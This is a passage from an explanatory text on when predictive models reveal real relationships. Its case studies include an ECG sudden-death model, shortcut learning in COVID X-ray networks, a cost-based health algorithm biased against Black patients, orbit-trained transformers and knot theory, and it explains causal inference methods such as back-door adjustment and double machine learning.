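The naming stage was less strict than in the mug-shot study. Obermeyer writes that "we found" the changes in aVL the most striking, so the researchers were themselves looking at the morphs, which Ludwig and Mullainathan had avoided. The risk of seeing a pattern that isn't there is smaller here, because the slur is measured by a formula rather than judged by eye. The formula can confirm that a slur predicts death, but not that the slur is the main thing the model uses or that another observer would have picked the same feature out of the movie.

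### A possible mechanism

The team explains the slur as a result of scarring. Each ECG lead picks up only the part of the heart's current that runs along the lead's line, so a current at right angles to that line leaves almost no trace. In a healthy heart, the current crosses the muscle in an orderly wave. Thin scars throughout the muscle could scatter that wave, so that more and more of it travels off the line and the recorded signal fades. Scattered currents can also set off fatal chaotic rhythms, which would explain why the slur and sudden death occur together.

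A little evidence supports this account. Among patients who had also had MRI scans of the heart, Obermeyer and Gossen report mild, widespread scarring in 33% of the high-risk patients and none of the others. Confirming the account would require samples of heart muscle. Obermeyer calls the link preliminary, and after a reviewer asked the team to label the idea as speculation, they rewrote the passage to emphasize this.

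### What the reviewers questioned

*Nature* published the reviewers' reports with the team's replies, all of which concern the version of the model trained on fewer records. One reviewer was surprised that a change in a single lead could be so closely tied to the model's predictions, and asked how well the other leads did. The team calculated the two differences in every lead and also trained 12 new models that each used one lead. These are some of the AUCs:

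| Lead | First difference | Second difference | Model using the whole lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| aVL | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| III | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| V5 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.82 |

The slur is easiest to see in aVL, but it predicts about as well in most other leads and by this measure better in some. Obermeyer admits that the result challenged what the team had believed, and takes it as a sign that the process affects the whole heart muscle. The result also shows a risk in naming patterns this way, because the researchers named the change where they noticed it, while the model had found useful evidence in almost every lead.

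The table also shows how much remains unnamed. The full model had an AUC of 0.84 and guessing gives 0.50, so the first difference in aVL has a completeness of $(0.58 - 0.50)/(0.84 - 0.50)$, or about 24%. Obermeyer replied that the team had chosen the slur for the ideas it suggests about the heart, since a simple measure of one visible change could not be expected to match the model.

The other reviewer asked whether the slur was new, because a missing dip in aVL often accompanies left axis deviation. The team compared the two in a regression that also included heart rate and the standard timings of the beat. A change of one standard deviation in the first difference in aVL was associated with a change of 0.10 percentage points in the risk of sudden death, compared with 0.08 points for the same change in the axis. The slur therefore seems to add information of its own. The second difference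 in aVL helped to predict dangerous rhythms, but its effect for sudden death was too small to distinguish from zero.

The tests abroad also drew criticism because the American data recorded dangerous rhythms instead of deaths and the Taiwanese patients had come to an emergency room, so neither group resembled the Swedish one. The first reviewer suggested moving these results to the supplement or dropping them. Obermeyer kept them in the main text with added warnings, arguing that no single definition of sudden cardiac death is reliable. Death certificates, for instance, can include sudden deaths unrelated to the heart's rhythm. In one test, the model was little better than chance at predicting arrests not caused by a faulty rhythm (AUC 0.585), which suggests that it had learned something specific to rhythm.

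The cutoff for high risk didn't carry over as well. In Sweden it selected 1.8% of ECGs at that stage of the work. When the second reviewer asked how the team would choose a cutoff for a new population, the team applied the Swedish one to the American data, and it selected 22.6%. About 11% of those ECGs preceded a dangerous rhythm within a year, so the group was at high risk, but few health systems could follow up more than a fifth of their patients. Obermeyer attributes the difference mainly to poorer and more unequal health in the United States. He also suspects that American hospitals look harder for these rhythms because they earn more when they document them. He tried to check this by counting heart monitors in the Swedish records, but found too few to tell whether he was right.

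The same reviewer noticed that in Sweden, recorded rhythms made up a smaller share of bad outcomes among the riskiest patients, and sudden deaths made up the rest. This could mean that the model was picking out people whom a defibrillator couldn't save. Obermeyer's explanation was that the riskiest patients often die before anyone records their rhythm. A simulation showed that about 10% less testing in the riskiest tenth of patients would be enough to produce the pattern. This made his explanation possible but didn't show that it was more likely than the reviewer's. The team revised the paper to mention both.

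The most important question for patients is whether defibrillators would help the new high-risk group, and the evidence on it is indirect. High-risk patients who already had one died suddenly 54.4% less often than expected. The slides show the calculation behind an earlier estimate of 53.7%. The baseline rate of sudden death was 0.44% a year. Being at high risk added 5.41 percentage points and having a defibrillator added 0.54, so the expected rate for someone with both was 6.39%. The actual rate was 3.43 points lower, or 53.7% below the expected rate.

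The 0.54 looks odd because it seems to mean that defibrillators raise the risk of sudden death. The second reviewer asked about a figure of this kind, and Obermeyer explained that doctors give defibrillators to patients they are worried about, often for reasons that neither the ECG nor the LVEF captures. As with the asthmatics in Pittsburgh, the records mix the effect of a treatment with the reasons for giving it, and this could distort the 54.4% as well. He was somewhat reassured that the same calculation for patients with a low LVEF gives a result close to that of randomized trials. Nobody has yet run trials in the new group. Sumeet Chugh, a specialist in cardiac arrest who took no part in the study, told Scientific American that much more research is needed before doctors use such findings to choose patients for defibrillators.

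The second reviewer was also disappointed that the team had not released the model's weights, without which others can hardly reproduce the predictions. Obermeyer said the team had withheld them because it was unclear how European privacy law applies to a model trained on patients' records, and that the team would reconsider after publication. He pointed out that others can test the slur without the weights. Any hospital with stored ECGs and a record of who died can calculate the two differences and check whether they predict sudden death.

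## Relationships that hold only in the records

The slurred heartbeat predicted sudden death or dangerous rhythms in Sweden, Taiwan and California, so the relationship is unlikely to be peculiar to one region's records. Many accurate models have never been tested across regions in this way, and some that were performed badly.

### X-rays from two sources

In 2020, when laboratory tests for COVID-19 were scarce in many places, several research groups reported that neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) investigated whether such networks recognize the disease or rely on shortcuts, patterns that are predictive in the collected data but fail in data collected differently. The study was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021.

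The groups had collected X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore matches the diagnosis perfectly, and a network can score well by recognizing the source without learning anything about lungs.

DeGrave and colleagues built the same kind of dataset by combining 408 X-rays of infected patients, which other researchers had gathered from journal figures and websites, with 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. A standard image network trained on these did very well on held-out images from the same sources, but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Performance was measured by AUC. Halving an AUC near 1 would leave the network no better than guessing, so the reported loss is presumably about half of its margin over guessing.

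They also trained a network on the Spanish images, which they had expected to be safer because they all came from one region and one research team. This network also did well on its own held-out images and poorly on the other dataset. The uninfected patients had all attended one hospital, the infected patients had attended several, and the two groups' images covered different periods.

The drop remained when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in the X-ray. They checked this because harder cases in the Spanish data could have caused the drop. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient's X-ray can look normal, while journal figures tend to show clear cases. Simpler models had the same drop.

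To find out what the network was using, the researchers made saliency maps. Some highlighted the lungs, as they should. Others highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows that appeared only in the images from journals and websites, the edges of the image, or the diaphragm. Radiologists don't routinely check the edges or the diaphragm for signs of COVID-19. The researchers also trained a generator to turn X-rays of uninfected patients into convincing X-rays of infected ones, and vice versa. It changed how cloudy the lungs looked, and cloudiness is a real sign of the disease, but it also added and removed letters and changed the borders.

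The researchers then edited some images by hand and ran the network again:

| Edit | Change in log-odds of COVID-19 | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Put the letter from a positive image on a negative one | +13.85 | About a million times higher |
| Put the letter from a negative image on a positive one | −5.63 | About 280 times lower |
| Move the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners | +6.57 | About 700 times higher |

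For each edit, at most 4 of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect. These figures come from individual images, so they show that a letter can outweigh everything else in a picture, but not that it usually does.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of disease account for only a minority of the network's performance. Half of the performance was lost at new hospitals, and some of what remained may depend on shortcuts that work at both the old and new hospitals. For example, infected and uninfected patients were positioned differently in the frame in both datasets. Networks can also recognize a patient's sex from an X-ray at a new hospital, which would help them predict infection wherever one sex is infected more often. Even a good score at a new hospital would therefore not prove that a network had learned to recognize the disease.

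People had to judge the evidence that the software located, because the pixels don't indicate that a letter in the corner has no bearing on the lungs. The researchers knew what the letter was for, and they knew from radiology which parts of the image doctors examine.

Later work automates part of this search. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness or contrast. If one of them can tell positive images from negative ones, with an AUC clearly different from 0.5, the dataset contains that shortcut. The networks found both shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection released by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. But someone has to think of a shortcut before training a network to detect it, so a dataset that passes may still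 contain others.

Channing and Ghosh (2025) warn in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* that machine learning researchers who lack expertise in a subject may train models on processed data without understanding the limits of the experiments that produced it. The models can then fit technical artifacts instead of biology. The COVIDx result is consistent with this account, but four datasets are too few to show that the curators' expertise made the difference.

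### Cost in place of need

Clean inputs don't help if the outcome column measures the wrong thing. American health systems run programs that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these tools.

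The researchers had data that outsiders rarely get: the software's inputs, its scores, the target it predicted and the patients' later health, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the next year. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

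The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs the next year were \$35,541 for Black patients and \$34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost \$1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate forecast of their costs understated how ill they were.

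The claims data don't show why less money went to Black patients' care. The researchers suggest that poverty, transport, work and child care can keep people from seeing a doctor, and that distrust and discrimination also play a part. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Patients with a Black doctor accepted more of the preventive care they were offered.

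Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models the same way, each on a different target, to see how much the choice of target mattered. The table describes the 3% of held-out patients whom each model scored highest.

| Target | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
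| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differ by only a few percentage points in how well they find costly or ill patients, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles. The larger change in the study's abstract, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. The simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which a working model has to predict.

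The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationwide and found the same problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, leaving the inputs and the training process unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

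Doctors could have corrected for the bias when they chose patients for the program, but they did so only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced a share of 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have produced 26.9%. Eligibility rules and other administrative factors also affected enrollment, so the doctors were not responsible for the whole difference.

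The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect target, because people who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses and the count may understate illness among patients with poor access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also compared laboratory results and blood pressure, and found that at the same score, Black patients were less healthy on these measures too.

Access to care can distort the inputs in a similar way. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. According to the checklist, these predictors are not relevant to strokes and only indicate that a patient uses a lot of health care. Such patients may also be more likely to have a stroke recorded.

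### Orbits without gravity

A model can also predict well from accurate inputs and the right target without having learned the law that produced the data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law for the force between two bodies of masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$:

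$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant. Unlike Kepler's ellipses, this law also applies to problems other than orbits.

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences of positions, each from a solar system with up to ten planets. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. On solar systems it had never seen, its $R^2$ was above 0.9999. They then looked for the law of gravity implied by its behavior:

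1. They trained the network further, this time to output the strength of the force on a planet. The training data covered 9,000 systems, plus two moments from each of 1,000 test systems.
2. They had the network predict the force at other moments in the test systems.
3. They gave these predictions, together with the true masses and distances, to a symbolic regression program, which searches for a short formula that fits the numbers.
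4. They repeated the search on five random samples of the predictions.

If the network had learned Newton's law, the program should have found it every time. Instead it found five different formulas, all wrong. One of them was

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$$

which leaves out both the distance and the second mass. Three of the five formulas had no distance in them at all.

As a control, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method that predicted each force from the two most similar cases with known forces. The same search recovered Newton's law from these predictions in all five samples, so the failure came from the transformer's predictions, not from the search.

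However, the control had an advantage. The force depends on a planet's own mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the planet's orbit around a much heavier sun, so the transformer could hardly have worked it out from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this. The masses in each test system stay the same, so the two known forces from that system contain the missing information. In a separate test on our own solar system, they rescaled the forces so that the masses no longer mattered, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. The formula this time was $F \propto m_1/e^{r}$, which at least falls with distance but is still wrong.

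Retraining a network for a new task may show how it adapts rather than everything it has learned. Vafa and colleagues chose this test because people use such networks as starting points for new tasks. Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest why adaptation can fail. Networks trained to predict moves almost always chose legal ones. But when the researchers retrained them to reconstruct the board, the networks often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The original training had rewarded them for predicting moves, and many different boards allow the same moves.

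Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit result came from design choices that can be changed. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting code, so the initial codes didn't show that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned the order. The best linear fit from the codes to the true coordinates had an $R^2$ of about 0.86, and it turned a circular orbit into a fuzzy cloud. A network that doesn't represent distance accurately is unlikely to learn a law that depends on distance, although this one could have stored distances in a more complicated form that a linear fit would miss.

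They replaced the bins with ordinary coordinates and added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up. The network then predicted orbits well, but it did so by fitting an ellipse to all the earlier positions and continuing the curve, as Kepler might have. To get Newton's forces, they also had to limit how far back the network could look. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

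$$\vec r(t + \Delta t) \approx 2\,\vec r(t) - \vec r(t - \Delta t) + \vec a(t)\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the gravitational acceleration $\vec a$ bends the path toward the sun. If the sun's mass is known, the last two positions are enough to calculate the next one. A network given only recent positions can't fit a whole ellipse, and Liu and colleagues report that their network developed internal representations of the force instead.

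This is good evidence that transformers can learn something like Newton's law from orbits, but the problem was easier than the original. In Liu and colleagues' simplified orbits, the sun always has the same mass, while in Vafa's data its mass varied tenfold. Two positions are not enough when the mass is unknown. Finding a force inside a network also doesn't test whether the network can use it on a new task.

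Liu and colleagues describe the short window as a simple, general assumption that requires little knowledge of the law, but they chose it because they knew that Newtonian mechanics works this way. Both versions of their network predict orbits, so someone who didn't know the law would need more than good predictions to decide which to trust. Analysts of hospital records usually have the same difficulty because they don't know the laws behind their data.

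The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* takes the result by Vafa and colleagues as a sign that reducing data to simple laws remains a human activity for now. It compares the transformer to Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the center yet predicted the planets impressively for a thousand years. The comparison suits that network, but later work by Liu and colleagues makes it a poor basis for generalizing about AI. Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025, giving them ten force values from each of five solar systems and asking for the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, but the prompt didn't identify the values as forces, the models were early by today's standards, and the task was to predict numbers rather than find a law.

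### What the checks can catch

Testing at a new site is the most familiar check, and running it takes little subject knowledge. It revealed the problem with the X-ray networks. It would not have revealed the problem with the cost score, because the gap between cost and need existed nationwide, or with the orbit network, because every simulated solar system obeyed the same law. Choosing a useful site does take some knowledge, because a second hospital with the same lettering and patient positioning would have made the X-ray networks look better than they were.

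Changing the inputs and rerunning the model can confirm a suspected shortcut. A program can swap random patches, but a person has to recognize that a patch contains a letter and know that the letter is medically irrelevant. This check can't reveal a bad target, since the cost score responded to its inputs much as a forecast of cost should. Changing the task revealed the problem with the orbit network. To devise that change, the researchers had to know to ask for force, which doesn't appear in a list of positions.

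The remaining check is to ask how each column came to exist. The cases so far suggest several questions:

- Did the positive and negative cases go through the same process? In the X-ray datasets they did not.
- Whom does the recorded outcome understate or overstate? Obermeyer and colleagues note that police records of crime also reflect closer scrutiny of some groups, which matters for any score that predicts arrests.
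- Does a value exist only because someone decided to look? Obermeyer suspected this of the heart rhythms in the American records.
- What did people do about a feature before the outcome occurred? Hospitals treated asthmatics with pneumonia more intensively, and no column recorded it.

A dataset rarely answers these questions, so the answers have to come from people who know how the records were made, or from what others have written about them. In the cost case, published research had shown for at least two decades that health systems spend less on Black patients than on others with the same needs, so anyone who had read it could have questioned the target before the software scored any patients.

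## From a learned association to the reason it holds

A relationship may hold at new sites, with clean inputs and an outcome column that measures the right thing, and still be a poor guide to action. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) gives the example of a teacher who uses students' grades to estimate how many hours they studied. If studying raises grades, the estimates could be good year after year. But adding five points to everyone's grade would not change how long they had studied.

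The records alone may not show which input influences the other. In the 100 records with inputs A and B, the two agree 80% of the time. If A causes B, half the records have A and 80% of those also have B, so 40 records have both. If B causes A, half have B and 80% of those also have A, so again 40 have both. The counts for A only, B only and neither are also the same in both cases. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, explain that data on any two dependent variables fit both directions equally well unless the analyst adds further assumptions.

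The two accounts differ only in what they predict when someone intervenes. When someone sets A to yes in every case, B will be yes in 80 of them if A causes B, but in only 50 if B causes A. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. In it, $P(Y \mid X = x)$ is the probability of $Y$ in cases where $X$ happens to equal $x$, and $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$ is the probability of $Y$ in cases where someone has made $X$ equal $x$.

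### Confounders, mediators and selection

A causal diagram has an arrow from each factor to whatever it directly influences. A confounder has arrows to both the feature and the outcome, as air pressure does in the barometer example:

$$\text{barometer reading} \leftarrow \text{air pressure} \rightarrow \text{storm}$$

The reading predicts storms although no arrow leads from it to the storm.

A mediator lies on the path from the feature to the outcome. If the Pittsburgh physicians were right, intensive care was a mediator:

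$$\text{asthma} \rightarrow \text{intensive care} \rightarrow \text{death}, \qquad \text{asthma} \rightarrow \text{death}$$

In the invented figures used earlier, 5% of asthmatics died under intensive care, 20% would have died without it, and 10% of other patients died, we assume under ordinary care. Through both paths combined, asthma lowers the risk of death by 5 percentage points, which is its total effect. If nobody gets intensive care, asthma raises the risk by 10 points, which is its direct effect. Both figures are correct, but a hospital deciding whom to send home needs the direct effect, because sending asthmatics home removes the mediator, intensive care.

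Selection into the data can create an association between things that have nothing to do with each other. Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, studied 2,901 American companies over 31 quarters and kept only those present throughout, which left out any that had delisted or been bought. This is how such a rule could mislead:

$$\text{heavy borrowing} \rightarrow \text{survival} \leftarrow \text{strong sales}$$

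Suppose half of 100 invented companies borrow heavily and half have strong sales. The two traits are unrelated, so there are 25 companies with each of the four combinations. The heavy borrowers with weak sales go bankrupt. Among the survivors, all 25 heavy borrowers have strong sales, compared with 25 of the other 50 companies. Someone who sees only the survivors might conclude that borrowing helps sales. Survival is a collider, meaning that in a causal diagram, arrows from both borrowing and sales point into it.

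### When partial dependence is a causal effect

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company has 200 customers and its sales staff offer discounts mainly to those who seem likely to leave.

| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100 | 100 |
| Customers given a discount | 20 | 80 |
| Renewal rate with a discount | 90% | 40% |
| Renewal rate without a discount | 80% | 30% |

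The discount raises renewals by 10 percentage points among both light and heavy users. Yet overall, 50% of customers with a discount renew, compared with 70% of those without one. The overall comparison is misleading because most of the discounts went to light users, who renew less often.

Pearl's back-door adjustment corrects this by averaging over all the customers instead of only those who received the discount:

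$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x)] = \sum_{c} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S = x,\, X_C = c]\; P(X_C = c)$$

Here $X_S$ is the discount and $X_C$ is usage. If everyone gets a discount, the renewal rate is half of 90% plus half of 40%, or 65%. If nobody does, it is 55%. The effect is 10 points, as it should be.

A partial dependence plot does the same calculation with the model's outputs. Zhao and Hastie point out that the two formulas are identical if the model's output is the expected outcome and $X_C$ contains all the other inputs. The plot therefore shows a causal effect if the model is close to the truth and the other inputs meet two conditions:

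- None of them is a consequence of the feature.
- Together they block every back-door path, meaning every route between the feature and the outcome that starts with an arrow into the feature.

Adjusting for a confounder blocks the path that runs through it. A collider already blocks its path, and adjusting for it opens the path and creates an association, just as looking only at surviving companies did. Zhao and Hastie show a diagram in which one factor is a confounder on one path and a collider on another, so adjusting for it alone closes the first path and opens the second. Adding an input can therefore improve a model's predictions while making its causal estimates worse.

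Zhao and Hastie tried this on housing data from 506 areas around Boston, which other researchers had gathered to find out what people pay for clean air. The partial dependence curves from three algorithms suggest that prices hardly respond to nitrogen oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and then drop. Reading the drop as an effect of pollution requires assuming that pollution doesn't influence any of the other inputs, such as crime, and that those inputs cover every confounder. Zhao and Hastie describe these assumptions as their subjective judgment, and leave open whether the drop is causal.

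Including mediators among the inputs can change the apparent effect of another input, as the same data show. In the raw data, houses farther from the city's employment centers cost more. With the other inputs held fixed, the model's curves slope the other way, which suggests that people will pay more to live very close to the center. Distance probably affects prices partly through things like crime, so the raw plot shows something closer to the total effect of distance, while the model's curves show its direct effect. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves more generally that partial dependence shows an input's natural direct effect on the model's output, which is the effect of changing that input while every other input keeps the value it already had.

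The requirement that the model be close to the truth can also be hard to meet. When Zhao and Hastie fitted three algorithms to data on 398 car models, the partial dependence curves all showed that acceleration has little effect on fuel economy, but the direction of the effect differed between them.

### What the records can't decide

The customer table could also have arisen in another way. The company may have handed out discounts first, and customers who paid less may then have taken the product less seriously and used it less. In that case, usage is a mediator. The total effect of a discount is the raw difference, a loss of 20 points, and the adjusted figure of +10 is only the part of the effect that doesn't pass through usage. A manager who assumed the wrong explanation would expand a discount scheme that drives customers away or cancel one that keeps them.

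All 200 records are the same in both histories, so to choose between the histories, someone has to know whether the sales staff looked at usage before making offers, or whether the usage column covers the months before or after the discount. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) states more generally that observational data alone can neither verify nor refute the back-door criterion. A statistician's blog post, *Are predictive models enough?* (2026), adds that causal theory helps identify which variables you need but don't have, whereas people building predictive models commonly start from the ones they have.

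### The bugs that seemed to keep customers

Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, work through a longer version of the customer problem. They simulated 10,000 customers, so they knew the true effect of every feature. They fitted boosted trees to predict who would renew a subscription, and used SHAP to describe the model. The model received eight features, which did not include how much each customer needed the product or how many bugs they had run into.

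| Feature | Effect according to SHAP | True effect on renewal | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | Raises renewal | None | Need for the product, not recorded |
| Discount | Lowers renewal | Raises it slightly | Need for the product, not recorded |
| Ad spending | Raises renewal | None | Usage and time since the last upgrade, both recorded |
| Sales calls | Raises renewal too little | Raises renewal | Other interactions, a mediator |
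| Regional economy | Raises renewal | Raises renewal | No error |

Customers who need the product use it more, so they run into more bugs, and they are also more likely to report them. They renew because they need the product, even though the bugs make renewal slightly less likely.

A finance team can use this model as it is to forecast next year's revenue, but it would badly mislead a team looking for ways to keep customers. Dillon and colleagues imagine telling the chief of engineering to introduce new bugs. Nobody would follow that advice, but advice to spend more on advertising sounds sensible, so the company might not discover the mistake until it had spent the money.

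The advertising error occurred even though both confounders were among the model's inputs, so the back-door conditions held. The error came from how the model was fit. The company spends more on advertising to customers who use the product heavily or have recently had an upgrade, so ad spending summarizes both. Boosted trees favor simple models, and using one summary is simpler than using two separate causes. The model could predict well this way, but it credited advertising with the effects of usage and upgrades.

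### What double machine learning repairs

Double machine learning is a method for estimating one feature's effect after removing what the confounders explain. It has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict the feature from its possible confounders, and keep the errors.
2. Train another model to predict the outcome from the same confounders, and keep the errors.
3. Fit the outcome's errors to the feature's errors. The slope is the estimated effect.

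In the invented table, 20% of heavy users get a discount and 82% renew. For a heavy user with a discount, the feature's error is $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. These customers renew 90% of the time, so the outcome's average error is $0.9 - 0.82 = 0.08$. For a heavy user without a discount, the two errors are −0.2 and −0.02. Among light users, 80% get a discount and 38% renew, so the errors are 0.2 and 0.02 with a discount, and −0.8 and −0.08 without. The outcome's average error is always a tenth of the feature's error, so the slope is 0.1, which is the correct effect of 10 percentage points.

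Dillon and colleagues applied this method to ad spending and correctly found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). For discounts, they estimated a large negative effect, although the true effect is slightly positive. The method can't remove the influence of a confounder that nobody recorded. Deleting usage from the invented table has the same result. The two models can then predict only the overall averages, 50% for discounts and 60% for renewals, and the slope comes out at −0.2. The estimates for ad spending and discounts come from the same software and look equally precise, so the analyst has to know about customers' needs to distrust the one for discounts.

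Mediators, unlike confounders, should be left out when estimating a feature's full effect. Sales calls lead to other interactions with the customer, which also encourage renewal. A model with both features divides the credit between them, and double machine learning that controls for interactions misses the part of the calls' effect that passes through them. Dropping interactions recovers the full effect of a call.

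When an analyst can't tell whether a feature is a confounder or a mediator, Dillon and colleagues consider it generally safer to control for it, because controlling for too much tends to hide real effects, while controlling for too little tends to produce false ones. This is reasonable for the features in their example but risky as a general rule, because controlling for a collider can also produce a false effect.

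### Settling the matter by experiment

If a coin toss decides who gets a discount, no arrow leads from usage, need or anything else to the discount. Heavy and light users are equally likely to receive one, so the unadjusted difference in renewal rates will be close to the true 10 points. The company doesn't need to measure customers' needs or even think of them. Ludwig and Mullainathan could similarly attribute their participants' decisions to grooming because a computer had altered the mug shots at random.

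Companies and governments can't always assign treatments at random, but they can sometimes use partial randomness. Dillon and colleagues give the example of emailing some customers to encourage them to try a new part of the product. Suppose the email goes to a random half of customers, and raises the share who try the new part by 20 percentage points and the renewal rate by 2. Trying the new part then raised the renewal rate by $2/20$, or 10 percentage points, among the customers whom the email persuaded. This assumes that the email had no other effect on renewals, such as reminding people that they had a subscription. Dillon and colleagues also mention cutoffs. If only customers who bring in more than \$5,000 a month qualify for a treatment, those just above and just below the cutoff should be otherwise similar.

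An experiment also tests whether acting on a forecast helps. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-year randomized trial in which data-driven advising raised graduation rates at Georgia State University by 7 percentage points. A study of Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils would drop out suggested that it had little or no effect on their success. The two results are hard to compare, because the Wisconsin study was observational and concerned schools rather than a university. But they fit the argument that an accurate warning is useful only if someone has an effective response to it. People may also ignore a model's advice. In a pilot, researchers randomly gave caseworkers a tool that suggested the best employment program for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers largely disregarded it.

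A trial can establish that a change works without showing how. The Georgia State result alone doesn't show whether students benefited from the data, the advisers' attention or something else. To find out, researchers would have to vary the parts separately or measure the steps between the change and its effect.

### Settling it by proof

In mathematics, a pattern found by an opaque model can be explained completely. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) reports a case from the study of knots, which are closed loops in space. A knot invariant is a quantity that stays the same however the loop is bent or stretched. Some invariants are geometric, such as the volume of the curved space around the knot, and others are algebraic, such as the signature, which is a whole number. Nobody had known of a connection between the signature and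 the geometric invariants.

The researchers trained a network to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric measurements. On held-out knots it was right 78% of the time, against a baseline of 25%, and it was never off by more than 2. To see which inputs mattered, they measured how strongly the network's loss $L$ responded to small changes in each input $x_i$, averaged over the dataset $\mathcal{X}$:

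$$r_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

Three measurements stood out, and a new network given only those three did just as well. All three describe the surface of a tube around the knot. One is the longitude $\lambda$, a length along the knot. The other two come from the meridian $\mu$, a complex number that describes the way around the tube.

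The attributions did not supply a formula. The mathematicians studied the three quantities and combined them into a new one, which they named the natural slope:

$$\text{slope}(K) = \text{Re}(\lambda/\mu)$$

A path that leaves a meridian at right angles and runs along the tube usually drifts around the tube before it returns to the meridian, and the slope measures how far. The slope turned out to be roughly twice the signature $\sigma(K)$, and a simple linear model using only the slope matched the network's 78%. For the knot 12a52, for example, the slope is −18.6 and twice the signature is −16.

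The team's first conjecture was that the gap between the two is limited by the knot's volume:

$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| < c_1 \text{vol}(K) + c_2$$

The conjecture was false, although several large datasets supported it. The mathematicians suspected that it might fail for certain braided knots, generated about 36,000 of them and found counterexamples. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021) explain the failure in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*. When three strands of a knot that run in the same direction are twisted together, each full twist changes the slope by about 9 but twice the signature by only about 8, so the gap between them grows by about 1 per twist while the volume stays bounded. Testing more knots from the original sources might never have revealed this, because such knots are far from typical.

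The corrected statement includes the injectivity radius, which is small when the space around the knot contains a very short loop:

$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| \le c \, \text{vol}(K)\, \text{inj}(K)^{-3}$$

The mathematicians proved this for every hyperbolic knot, the kind to which these measurements apply. Their proof also shows that the geometry and the algebra approximately agree because both are tied to the same surface. They constructed a surface whose edge is the knot and that follows the natural slope as closely as possible, then showed that it can't be too complicated. An older theorem gives a way to calculate the signature from any such surface.

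The extent of the network's contribution is disputed. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2021) notes in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* that machine learning's only contributions were to show that the signature was predictable and to narrow the inputs to three. He argues that conventional statistics would probably have done as well as a network with 200,000 parameters, since there were a dozen inputs and the underlying relationship was simple. He thinks the network played a larger role in the project's other result, in a branch of algebra, where the attributions pointed to a feature of some very large graphs that the mathematicians had not expected to matter.

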